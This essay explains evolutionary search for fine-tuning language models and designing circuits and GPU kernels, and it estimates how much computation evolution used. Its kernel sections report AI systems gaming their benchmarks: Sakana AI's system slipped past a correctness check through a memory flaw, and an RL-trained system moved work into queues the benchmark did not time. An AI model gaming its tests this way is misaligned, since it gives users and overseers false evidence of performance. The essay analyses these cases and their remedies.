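Every method had the same budget of training answers to score, and the evolution strategy usually matched reinforcement learning's accuracy using less than 20% of that budget. Qiu's team also tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings throughout. In a second task, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols unless the team added a penalty for diverging from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't learn to do this, even without the penalty.

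Later work has been less favourable. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises the study for relying mostly on one dataset and for not thoroughly analysing how the model degrades as training continues. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares the evolution strategy with GRPO on four tasks, using a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

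| | Before | GRPO | Evolution, 100 rounds | Evolution, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Computation relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

The evolution strategy did at least as well as GRPO on most tasks, but its lead on Countdown after 100 rounds was less than one point. It also evaluated 600,000 answers per task in 100 rounds, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO, contrary to the efficiency Qiu's team reported. GRPO did not get a matching budget, so it is unclear whether more computation would have closed the remaining gaps.

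Other groups have compared the two methods using more equal amounts of computation. They count scoring an answer with an evolution strategy as a quarter of the computation of a GRPO answer, which needs a backward pass and a comparison with the original model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore matches 32 perturbations against groups of 8 GRPO answers. It reports that evolution gives broader "reasoning coverage", which usually means the share of problems a model solves in at least one of many attempts. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which trains models for tasks with many steps, estimates that evolution took about half as much computation as a matched GRPO set-up on two tasks. Published figures for evolution's computation therefore range from half of GRPO's to eleven times as much, mainly because the groups chose different numbers of perturbations, questions and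 rounds.

### Why 30 perturbations can be enough

According to the error formula, 30 perturbations of a model with 4 billion weights give an estimate that is almost pure noise, with a squared error more than 100 million times the squared length of the gradient. Training can still work if most of the noise is in directions that don't affect the loss. Suppose the loss in the 1,000-dimensional example depended on only two of the coordinates. The other 998 would contribute nearly all the error, but moving along them would not change the loss. In the two that affect the loss, the estimate would be as good as in the 2-dimensional example, and two steps would again be enough.

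Fine-tuning seems to resemble this case. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a model along a small number of directions can work as well as adjusting all its weights freely. Qiu and colleagues suggested this as the reason their small population sufficed, and Hoy's measurements support them. If the weights only wandered at random, the total change after T rounds would have a length of about

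α × √(Td/N).

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and 4.02 billion weights, this comes to 86.8. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after training with the evolution strategy on Countdown, so almost all of the change to the weights was noise. GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy with a value of 1.0.

Noise that doesn't affect one task can still harm performance on others. After the model trained on all four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But evolution improved the model's score for following instructions by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3. A larger population would reduce the drift but require more tests.

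Gan and Isola (2026) provide the random-sampling baseline in *Neural Thickets*. (Yulu Gan also worked on Qiu's study.) They tested up to 5,000 random perturbations of a pretrained model in a single round, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. With equal training computation, the group mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy. However, each answer takes about 50 times as much computation with 50 models, and voting also helps the other three methods, raising them all to about 79% on Countdown with 50 votes. The best single perturbation did much worse than the group, so repeated rounds are still useful for getting one good model without further training.

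Part of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the voting models gained 19.0 percentage points by putting correct answers in the format the checker expected and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model had got wrong. Some of GRPO's gains on GSM8K also came from formatting.

Gan and Isola also found that helpful perturbations are more common around larger models. When they tried the method on networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Evolution can fine-tune pretrained models with few tests because gradient descent has already brought them to a region full of good solutions.

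### Testing a million perturbations

Ordinary evolution strategies also use GPUs badly. A GPU is fastest when it applies the same weights to many inputs, but each perturbed network has its own weights. Perturbing a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a method called EGGROLL that can build the perturbation from two lists, a and b, of 4,096 numbers each. The change to the weight in row i and column j is σaᵢbⱼ. For an input u, the layer then computes

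(W + σabᵀ)u = Wu + σa(b·u).

The GPU can do the heavy computation, the product Wu, for the whole population together and then add a quick correction for each member. Sarkar's team reports a hundredfold speedup for billion-parameter models with large populations, and up to 91% of the speed of simply running the network. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that these simpler perturbations increase the estimate's variance by only 0.098% for a matrix of this size.

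The team fine-tuned RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that keep a fixed-size memory of the text, which leaves room on the GPU for more perturbations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at a time, compared with 64 for GRPO. In the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, 12 hours on 32 GPUs raised accuracy from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on another competition. EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO with Qwen models, which are ordinary Transformers, so its lead depends partly on the type of model.

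EGGROLL can still be improved. Kaya and Hashemi dropped its mirror-image tests and instead compared each perturbation's result with the average result of the others, which halves the number of tests per perturbation. Given equal time, their version clearly beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and was not clearly worse in any.

### Memory, rounding and missing gradients

Evolution's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from the forward pass, and the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two further numbers for every weight. An evolution strategy needs little more memory than running the model. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) puts the requirement for a 30-billion-parameter model at about 60 GB, compared with 600 GB for backpropagation with Adam. That could let someone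 fine-tune the model on one large GPU instead of a cluster. The memory demands of backpropagation also prevented Sarkar and colleagues from running GRPO on their 14-billion-parameter model for comparison.

Evolution can also train a network in the low-precision arithmetic it will use when running. Rounding weights to 8-bit whole numbers saves memory and energy, but a rounded function changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Engineers often work around this by treating the rounding as smooth during training. Sarkar's team rounded a 7-billion-parameter model to 8 bits, which left it unable to solve any GSM8K problems, then used EGGROLL to recover part of its ability. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to spiking networks, which also lack a useful gradient.

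Evolution makes it simpler to set up training for consistent answers to separate inputs, but other methods can do it too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate answer about whether it knows. The paper argues that standard backpropagation can't optimise agreement across two separate inputs. That claim goes too far, because a loss can combine the outputs of two forward passes, and reinforcement learning can reward a pair of answers jointly.

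### Training from scratch

Pretraining, in which a network learns language from random initial weights, is much harder for evolution. Sarkar's team pretrained a small recurrent network that used only 8-bit whole numbers by evolving populations of up to 1,048,576. The network needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text (fewer is better), while a Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent, needed 3.58. Both trained on the same amount of text per step, but the largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

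The baseline was also weak. It used plain gradient descent, whereas engineers normally train Transformers with Adam. For comparison, ordinary file compression can get English text down to about 3 bits per byte. The experiment shows that evolution can train a network that backpropagation handles badly. It also shows that evolution can learn more from limited text when computation is plentiful, but not that it can pretrain with less computation.

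Chaubard and colleagues tested pretraining more extensively, with a close relative of evolution strategies that perturbs each weight up or down. They trained several networks of about 8.44 million parameters for about 150 GPU-hours each. A single network reached between 2.9 and 3.0 bits per byte, and their reproduction of EGGROLL reached 3.2. They then redesigned the network by hand to suit the search, replacing it with two smaller ones that learned separately from different parts of the text, so that perturbing one added no noise to the other's score. This improved the result to 2.5.

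The study used about 80,000 GPU-hours, and none of its same-size comparisons went beyond 8.44 million parameters. The largest model that Qiu's team fine-tuned is about 950 times bigger. Under the scaling rule from Chaubard's group, pretraining a model of that size with equally accurate steps would take about 900,000 times as much computation per step, compared with about 950 times as much for backpropagation.

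## What does an evolved design cost in reliability, checking and understanding?

The search effort discussed so far has mostly been the computation needed to find a design. People also have to make sure that the design works outside the test used to select it, and sometimes understand it well enough to repair or change it. Engineers provide for much of this in advance by including parts that don't improve a design's performance under normal conditions.

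Spare copies are a simple example. Suppose a circuit has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. An engineer can build three copies and add a small circuit that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. If the copies fail independently and the voting circuit never fails, the chance of failure falls to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The spare copies make failures about 34 times rarer but require slightly more than three times as many parts. An evolutionary algorithm that tests only undamaged circuits doesn't reward these copies. If the fitness function also rewards small size, the search will tend to delete them, leaving a circuit that performs as well in the test as the engineer's with about a third of the parts. Even without that reward, mutations can break a spare copy without lowering the score.

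The same applies to parts that help a circuit tolerate heat or make it easier to test, and to the separation between modules, which lets engineers change one without affecting the others. Evolution can produce such features if the tests require them. For example, researchers have evolved fault-tolerant circuits by making gates fail during testing.

### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers usually set its frequency with a resistor and a capacitor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip and cost extra to add outside it, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment.

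The circuits ran on a real board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches to connect them. The target was 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz). In early trials, Layzell had found that a score for oscillation alone gave evolution nothing to select, because random transistor circuits almost never oscillate. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise. The equipment took 20 samples of the output's frequency, f, and strength, a, over 2 milliseconds and calculated

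a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

using the average values of a and f. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency near the target. Layzell had guarded against one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains wiring, by giving no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or less.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and changed frequency rapidly. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and these waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

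A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. In this circuit, the copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by holding a hand near the circuit. The output voltage rose and stayed high, but fell if the person made contact with earth.

Selection kept these circuits because the formula gave them high scores. The equipment converted 25 kHz to 3 volts, so k × 25,000 = 3. If a is also in volts, a real oscillator with an output of 0.1 volts scores 3.1, and a radio that picks up a steady 0.03-volt signal at the same frequency scores 3.03. A longer test would probably have exposed the radios. But loading, settling and sampling took only about 8 milliseconds per circuit, so sampling for 200 milliseconds instead of 2 would have made each test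 about 26 times as long.

A parts list for one of the radios would show ten transistors and no capacitor, but it would leave out the switches, the board and the PC that supplied the signal. The real oscillators also depended on their particular transistors and on their surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Some earlier circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to measure them.

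### Flawed simulators and scores

Evolving designs in simulation keeps out stray radio waves, but the simulator may have errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers in the field. One concerns soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator calculated the motion of smaller robots in coarser time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so coarse that their lowest cells could sink into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed the cells back out. This gave the robots free energy and they vibrated quickly across the floor, so they would have looked very efficient to anyone comparing their speed with their number of cells.

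Measures of resource use can be flawed as well. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one project, the researchers limited the processor time that a repaired program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. In another, the tests checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, and the winning repair always returned an empty list.

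We can't estimate from these accounts how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. But an enormous saving is generally a reason to distrust an evolved design, because selection favours whatever raises the score, and an error in the test can often raise it much further than a real improvement could.

### From 100 times faster to 1.5 times

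In February 2025 Sakana AI, which later released ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to translate common neural-network operations into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's framework for programming GPUs, and then used evolutionary search to make the kernels faster. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks (Gareth Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

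Users soon found they could not reproduce the results. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug. Within days, Sakana AI apologised and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing system, explains a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana AI used. The test ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel right after it. The new kernel could receive the same memory for its output that the PyTorch version had used, with the correct answer still in it, so a kernel that did only part of the work would pass. Running the new kernel first removes the problem.

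The February figures come from *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) and its project page. After the flaw emerged, Nikkei Asia quoted Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, as expecting gains of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The September figures come from *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

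| Date | Speed relative to PyTorch | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 381 and 147 times | two of the most successful operations |
| February 2025 | 1.34 times (median) | all 250 tasks |
| After the flaw emerged | 1.1 to 2 times | preliminary estimate |
| September 2025 | 3.13 times (average) | new run on 200 tasks |
| September 2025 | 1.49 times (average) | the same run without flawed tasks |

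The original median was far more modest than the headline figure. The September figures come from a new run with a revised system, so we can't infer from them what the February kernels would have scored under a sound test.

Many of the tasks were flawed too, and the team excluded nearly 90 of the 200. In one, the PyTorch version treated a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, as if it were full. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes a billion multiplications when a million are enough. The evolved kernel skipped the zeros and ran 51 times as fast. Any competent engineer's version might have done the same. In another task, the final steps turned every input into the same constant, so a kernel that only produced the constant was 124 times as fast.

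Methods other than evolution have also exploited KernelBench. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that moved work into parallel queues that the benchmark did not time. Any intensive search for a higher score can end up exploiting flaws in the scoring.

The corrected gain could still be worth having. Generating each kernel took about $5 in language-model fees and less than two hours on four GPUs. A kernel that runs 1.49 times as fast saves about a third of the running time, so it would make up for eight GPU-hours of search after replacing about 24 GPU-hours of the old kernel's work. This assumes that users need the input sizes it was optimised for. On other sizes, kernels for two of the simpler operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a more complex operation kept it. Thompson's circuit was similarly limited to a narrow temperature range.

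### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy is to correct the flaw and run the search again, which takes work and may expose another flaw. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to rule this out, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

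Testing each candidate under more conditions catches many problems earlier but multiplies the time or equipment the search needs. On the chips that Whitley and colleagues used, loading an oscillator and measuring it took about 4.5 seconds, so 100 generations of 50 circuits needed about six hours. Testing every circuit on ten chips in turn would take 60 hours, or require ten sets of equipment. They could not speed up an ordinary run by sharing the population among several chips, because the same circuit behaves differently on each. One way to limit the extra testing is to test only promising candidates under the full range of conditions.

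Sakana AI's revised system used language models to screen candidate kernels, because compiling one for a real test took at least a minute. The language models inspected eight proposals and selected the best four for testing. On kernels for running a network rather than training one, screening raised the share that worked from 55–70% to 80–85%. Screening saves computation, but the language models make mistakes, so the real test is still necessary.

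A formal equivalence check proves that a design gives the same output as a reference for every input. The SAT solver that researchers used on evolved logic circuits does this, though in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with circuit size. The proof covers only what the model of the hardware includes. A check on a model of just the ten transistors would not have revealed that Layzell's radios relied on signals from a nearby PC.

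GPU kernels are also hard to check because computers round the results of most calculations, so a correct fast kernel may not match the reference exactly. Someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and which inputs the kernel must handle. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes recording these decisions in a formal specification that also requires testing on input sizes the benchmark did not use. It concedes that this won't eliminate the exploitation of tests.

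Penalising complexity takes almost no extra computation, because a program can count parts. It removes useless parts and leaves less to inspect. But it also removes spare copies and safety margins unless the design fails its tests without them, so it works best alongside tests under varied conditions. A small design can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's 32-cell circuit shows.

The remedy that takes the least work is often to give only the winning designs a second, stricter test. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies this to Sakana AI's published kernels. For each of 59 problems, a language model inspected the fastest kernel. If the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch's routines, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest.

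Simple arithmetic can serve as a second test, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. Sakana AI claimed a 147-fold speed-up for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal. Skipping the zeros leaves about a sixth of the multiplications, so it can explain a sixfold speed-up but not a 147-fold one. This check takes a few minutes and needs no GPU.

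A second test loses much of its value if its results help decide which designs survive. In another of Lehman and colleagues' accounts, Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system ran the new program in a separate test and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

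### Does evolution make designs hard to understand?

Thompson's group partly explained his evolved circuit, the usual example of an incomprehensible evolved design. They worked out how two of its three main sections turn the first section's signals into a steady output, but they never identified the source of its timing. They also showed that the circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state whenever the input is high, which makes a sudden failure after months of normal operation very unlikely. Some users would value that assurance more than a full explanation.

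Other evolved designs are easy to read because they consist of operations with defined effects. A sorting network is a list of comparators, and AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres fits on one line. The behaviour of a transistor circuit on a real board also depends on stray capacitance, leakage and any signals in the room, and no diagram shows them all.

Even a puzzling program can often be understood. Lehman and colleagues describe a set of rules that Babak Hodjat evolved for a multiplexer, which selects one of several inputs and passes it on. The set seemed too small for the job, yet it gave the right answer in every possible case. Careful examination of the code showed that the solution also relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, which a count of the rules leaves out.

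Even readable code needs careful checking, because its comments can be wrong. Lange and colleagues print the kernel for diagonal matrices that ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A comment in it begins "Write only if in bounds", but the code below writes a zero even when the position is out of bounds. If the width of the matrix is not a multiple of 128, those zeros can overwrite correct results at the start of the next row. KernelBench tested only one size, so the kernel passed. A CUDA programmer can find this mistake by reading the code itself.

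AmoebaNet, the evolved image classifier, is hard to understand mostly because it has millions of interacting weights with no assigned meanings, rather than because it was evolved. Evolution produced its architecture, which fits in a small diagram. Gradient descent set the weights, and researchers can explain only parts of what such weights do. Setting them with an evolution strategy instead would not make them any easier to understand.

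The search method has some effect on how easy an evolved design is to understand. People divide programs into named pieces so they can follow their own work. Random mutation doesn't tend to produce such divisions, and selection for performance doesn't favor a clear design over a tangled one that scores the same. Language models learned to program from human code, so their variations usually keep familiar structures and names.

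It matters less that a design is hard to understand when people can easily test a replacement. When its orbit changed, the NASA group replaced its antenna within a month without a theory of why the old shape had worked, because it had a simulator it could trust. A manufacturer of Layzell's oscillators would have to test every change on a physical board, because the circuits did not oscillate when Layzell simulated them with all the stray capacitance he expected.

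## Does biological evolution outdo engineers, and does that show how hard intelligence is to build?

Organisms have evolved ways to fly, swim, pump fluids and store energy, and engineers have worked on the same problems. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists 32 such problems. The group wanted to learn how long engineers take to match nature and how efficient their first successful machines are, and then apply the pattern to intelligence. Natural selection has had billions of years, and it acts in the real world, so it can't exploit a flawed simulator as an evolutionary algorithm can.

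### Butterflies, albatrosses and aircraft

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and ten machines on two measures: distance flown per unit of energy, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. The table shows six of the twelve, using the middle estimate where there was a range.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m) | Distance per kilojoule (m) |
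|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aircraft | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr beats the albatross by a factor of about 50 on the first measure, but the butterfly beats the Zephyr by a factor of more than 200 on the second. The second measure mostly favors light fliers, since, judging by the figures, the butterfly weighs about 0.6 grams and the 747 about 290 tonnes. An airline would care about the first measure because it has to move people and cargo.

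The result also depends on which designs are compared. When AI Impacts first published the comparison in December 2020, it did not include the Zephyr. On one measure, the albatross was then two to eight times ahead of the best machine, the 747. On the other, the butterfly led by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. Adding the Zephyr in 2022 reversed the first result and greatly reduced the butterfly's lead. AI Impacts chose the entries informally, could not find data on very small drones, and notes that neither engineers nor evolution had optimised any of these designs purely for either measure.

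The Zephyr's score has a further problem, which is that AI Impacts did not count the energy it gained from the sun during flight. We can check how much this matters. In steady level flight, the energy an aircraft needs per metre is at least its drag, and its weight divided by its drag is its glide ratio. So

mass × distance per joule = glide ratio × efficiency / 9.81,

where efficiency is the share of the energy supply that goes into pushing the aircraft forwards. The 747's 0.61 implies a glide ratio times efficiency of 6, which is about right for an airliner with a glide ratio of 17 and engines that are 35% efficient. The Zephyr's 111.7 implies about 1,100, but the best gliders have glide ratios of only about 70. If the Zephyr has a glide ratio of 30 and an efficiency of 75% (both guesses), it would score about 2.3, level with the albatross.

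But the albatross also gets free energy from the wind. A bird with a glide ratio of 20 and muscles that turn a little under a quarter of its food energy into work would score about 0.5 in still air, slightly less than the 747. If we count all the energy, engineers are probably ahead on this measure by a factor of about five rather than 50.

The early aircraft are more relevant to AI. The Wright Flyer scored about a fiftieth as much as the albatross, so engineers built a working aircraft long before an efficient one.

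### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. A data centre serves a great many users at once, so a fair comparison of its power use with the brain's has to specify a task and how long a person would take to do it.

Whether a person or an AI model uses less energy to write a short answer depends on how long the person takes. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines but not training. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. A person who takes ten minutes to write an equally good answer uses about 3.3 watt-hours of brain energy, 14 times as much as Gemini, but one who takes 20 seconds uses less than half as much as Gemini. The whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 0.24 watt-hours in 9 seconds.

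Longer tasks are harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a desktop computer, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI doesn't give the energy used, but we can estimate it from data centre figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, describes a data centre with the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. A task that kept one such chip busy for 40 minutes would use about 1 kilowatt-hour, as much as a brain uses in 52 hours, so the brain would be far more efficient. If the chip handled 20 tasks at once, each would use as much as a brain does in 2.6 hours, and the brain would use less energy only if the person finished the task faster than that.

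Learning takes far more energy in a machine than in a brain. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the most for any model in its database (Our World in Data, December 2026). If the training ran on chips like these at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it used about 1 terawatt-hour, as much as 200,000 brains use in 30 years. Newer chips could reduce this severalfold. But OpenAI can copy the trained model using almost no energy, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Once the model does the work of 200,000 people, its training has used no more energy than their brains did while they grew up and learned their jobs.

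None of this includes the search that produced the design of the brain, which evolution carried out before any of those people were born.

### The argument from evolution to AI

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument that this search tells us something about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers are its best-known proponents. Chalmers's version has two premises:

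1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Moravec compared building intelligence to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. The analogy is much better evidence that intelligence can be built than that it will be built soon. People had watched birds throughout human history, but nobody built a working aeroplane until 1903.

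Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of supporting the second premise. One is an argument about the difficulty of the problem. If blind evolution produced intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for evolution, and it should not be extremely hard for engineers either. They point out that the step from evolution to engineers needs its own evidence, since the history of life doesn't show how good AI researchers are. People have matched evolutionary search at designing small sorting networks and image classifiers, which supports the step a little, but a mind is a much larger problem. Someone who is already confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

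The other way assumes only that computers will become fast enough to repeat what evolution did. Engineers could then evolve an intelligent program without understanding intelligence. The argument therefore depends on how much computation evolution used.

### How much did evolution compute?

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only nervous systems, in four steps:

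1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons.
2. Adding other animals raises this to about 10²⁵.
3. Simulating a neuron takes anything from about one operation per second to about ten billion, depending on the detail.
4. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life.

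Multiplying these gives the required computer speed. The last column converts that speed into a total for the whole run, which is easier to compare with other estimates.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very abstract | 1 | 10³⁴ per second | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ per second | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
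| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ per second | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments in each neuron | up to 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ per second | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, but their own inputs put the lower end at about 10³⁴. When they wrote, the fastest computer ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second and speeds were rising tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would have reached about 10³¹. They concluded that a century would not be enough, which is clearly true if the lower end is 10³⁴ but only marginally true if it is 10³¹.

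An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and know of no good way to narrow that down. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the computation needed for the most detailed simulation in the table to about that of GPT-6 Astra, but with savings of only 5, even the crudest simulation would be far out of reach.

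Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, which became very influential among people concerned with AI safety. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the steps. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10²¹ alive at any time and each brain performing about 10⁴ operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so

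10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra used this as one of several "anchors" for the computation needed to train transformative AI, and gave it a weight of only 10%. The anchor assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Many readers, including Sempere, have instead treated it as an upper bound, because they think repeating evolution would very probably work.

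Sempere objects that the figure isn't an upper bound, because it includes the brains but not the world they lived in. An animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so a simulation has to compute the surroundings too. Sempere estimates that running Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Giving every worm its own copy would multiply Cotra's total by 50 million, although many worms could share a world. In the discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one reply argues that simple games might be enough if they were played for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has tested either idea at close to the required scale, and the environment is the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

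*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects the criticisms and the size of each. It lists figures as high as 10⁶⁰ operations, for a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt prefer a ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁰, which is lower than Cotra's estimate. They describe converting the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the rate a human body achieves, or at a brain's rate in a second version that gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. A rough check gives a much higher number. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10³³ joules in 10¹⁶ seconds, and a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts would turn that into about 10⁴⁷ operations. Their draft ceiling must therefore depend on other assumptions, and I would not use it to rule out the higher estimates.

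### A hundred trillion times less

GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations are about a hundred trillion times fewer than Cotra's 10⁴¹. Some newer models may have used more, since Epoch AI's database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the latest. But even a run ten times as large would barely change the comparison. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in 20 years, but the rate can't last that long without huge gains in energy efficiency. At 1 terawatt-hour per 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10⁴¹ would use about 3 billion years of the world's current electricity generation.

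OpenAI used this tiny fraction of evolution's computation to train a model that scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. So engineers can get much of what people call intelligence with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, which is strong evidence against treating the anchor as a requirement.

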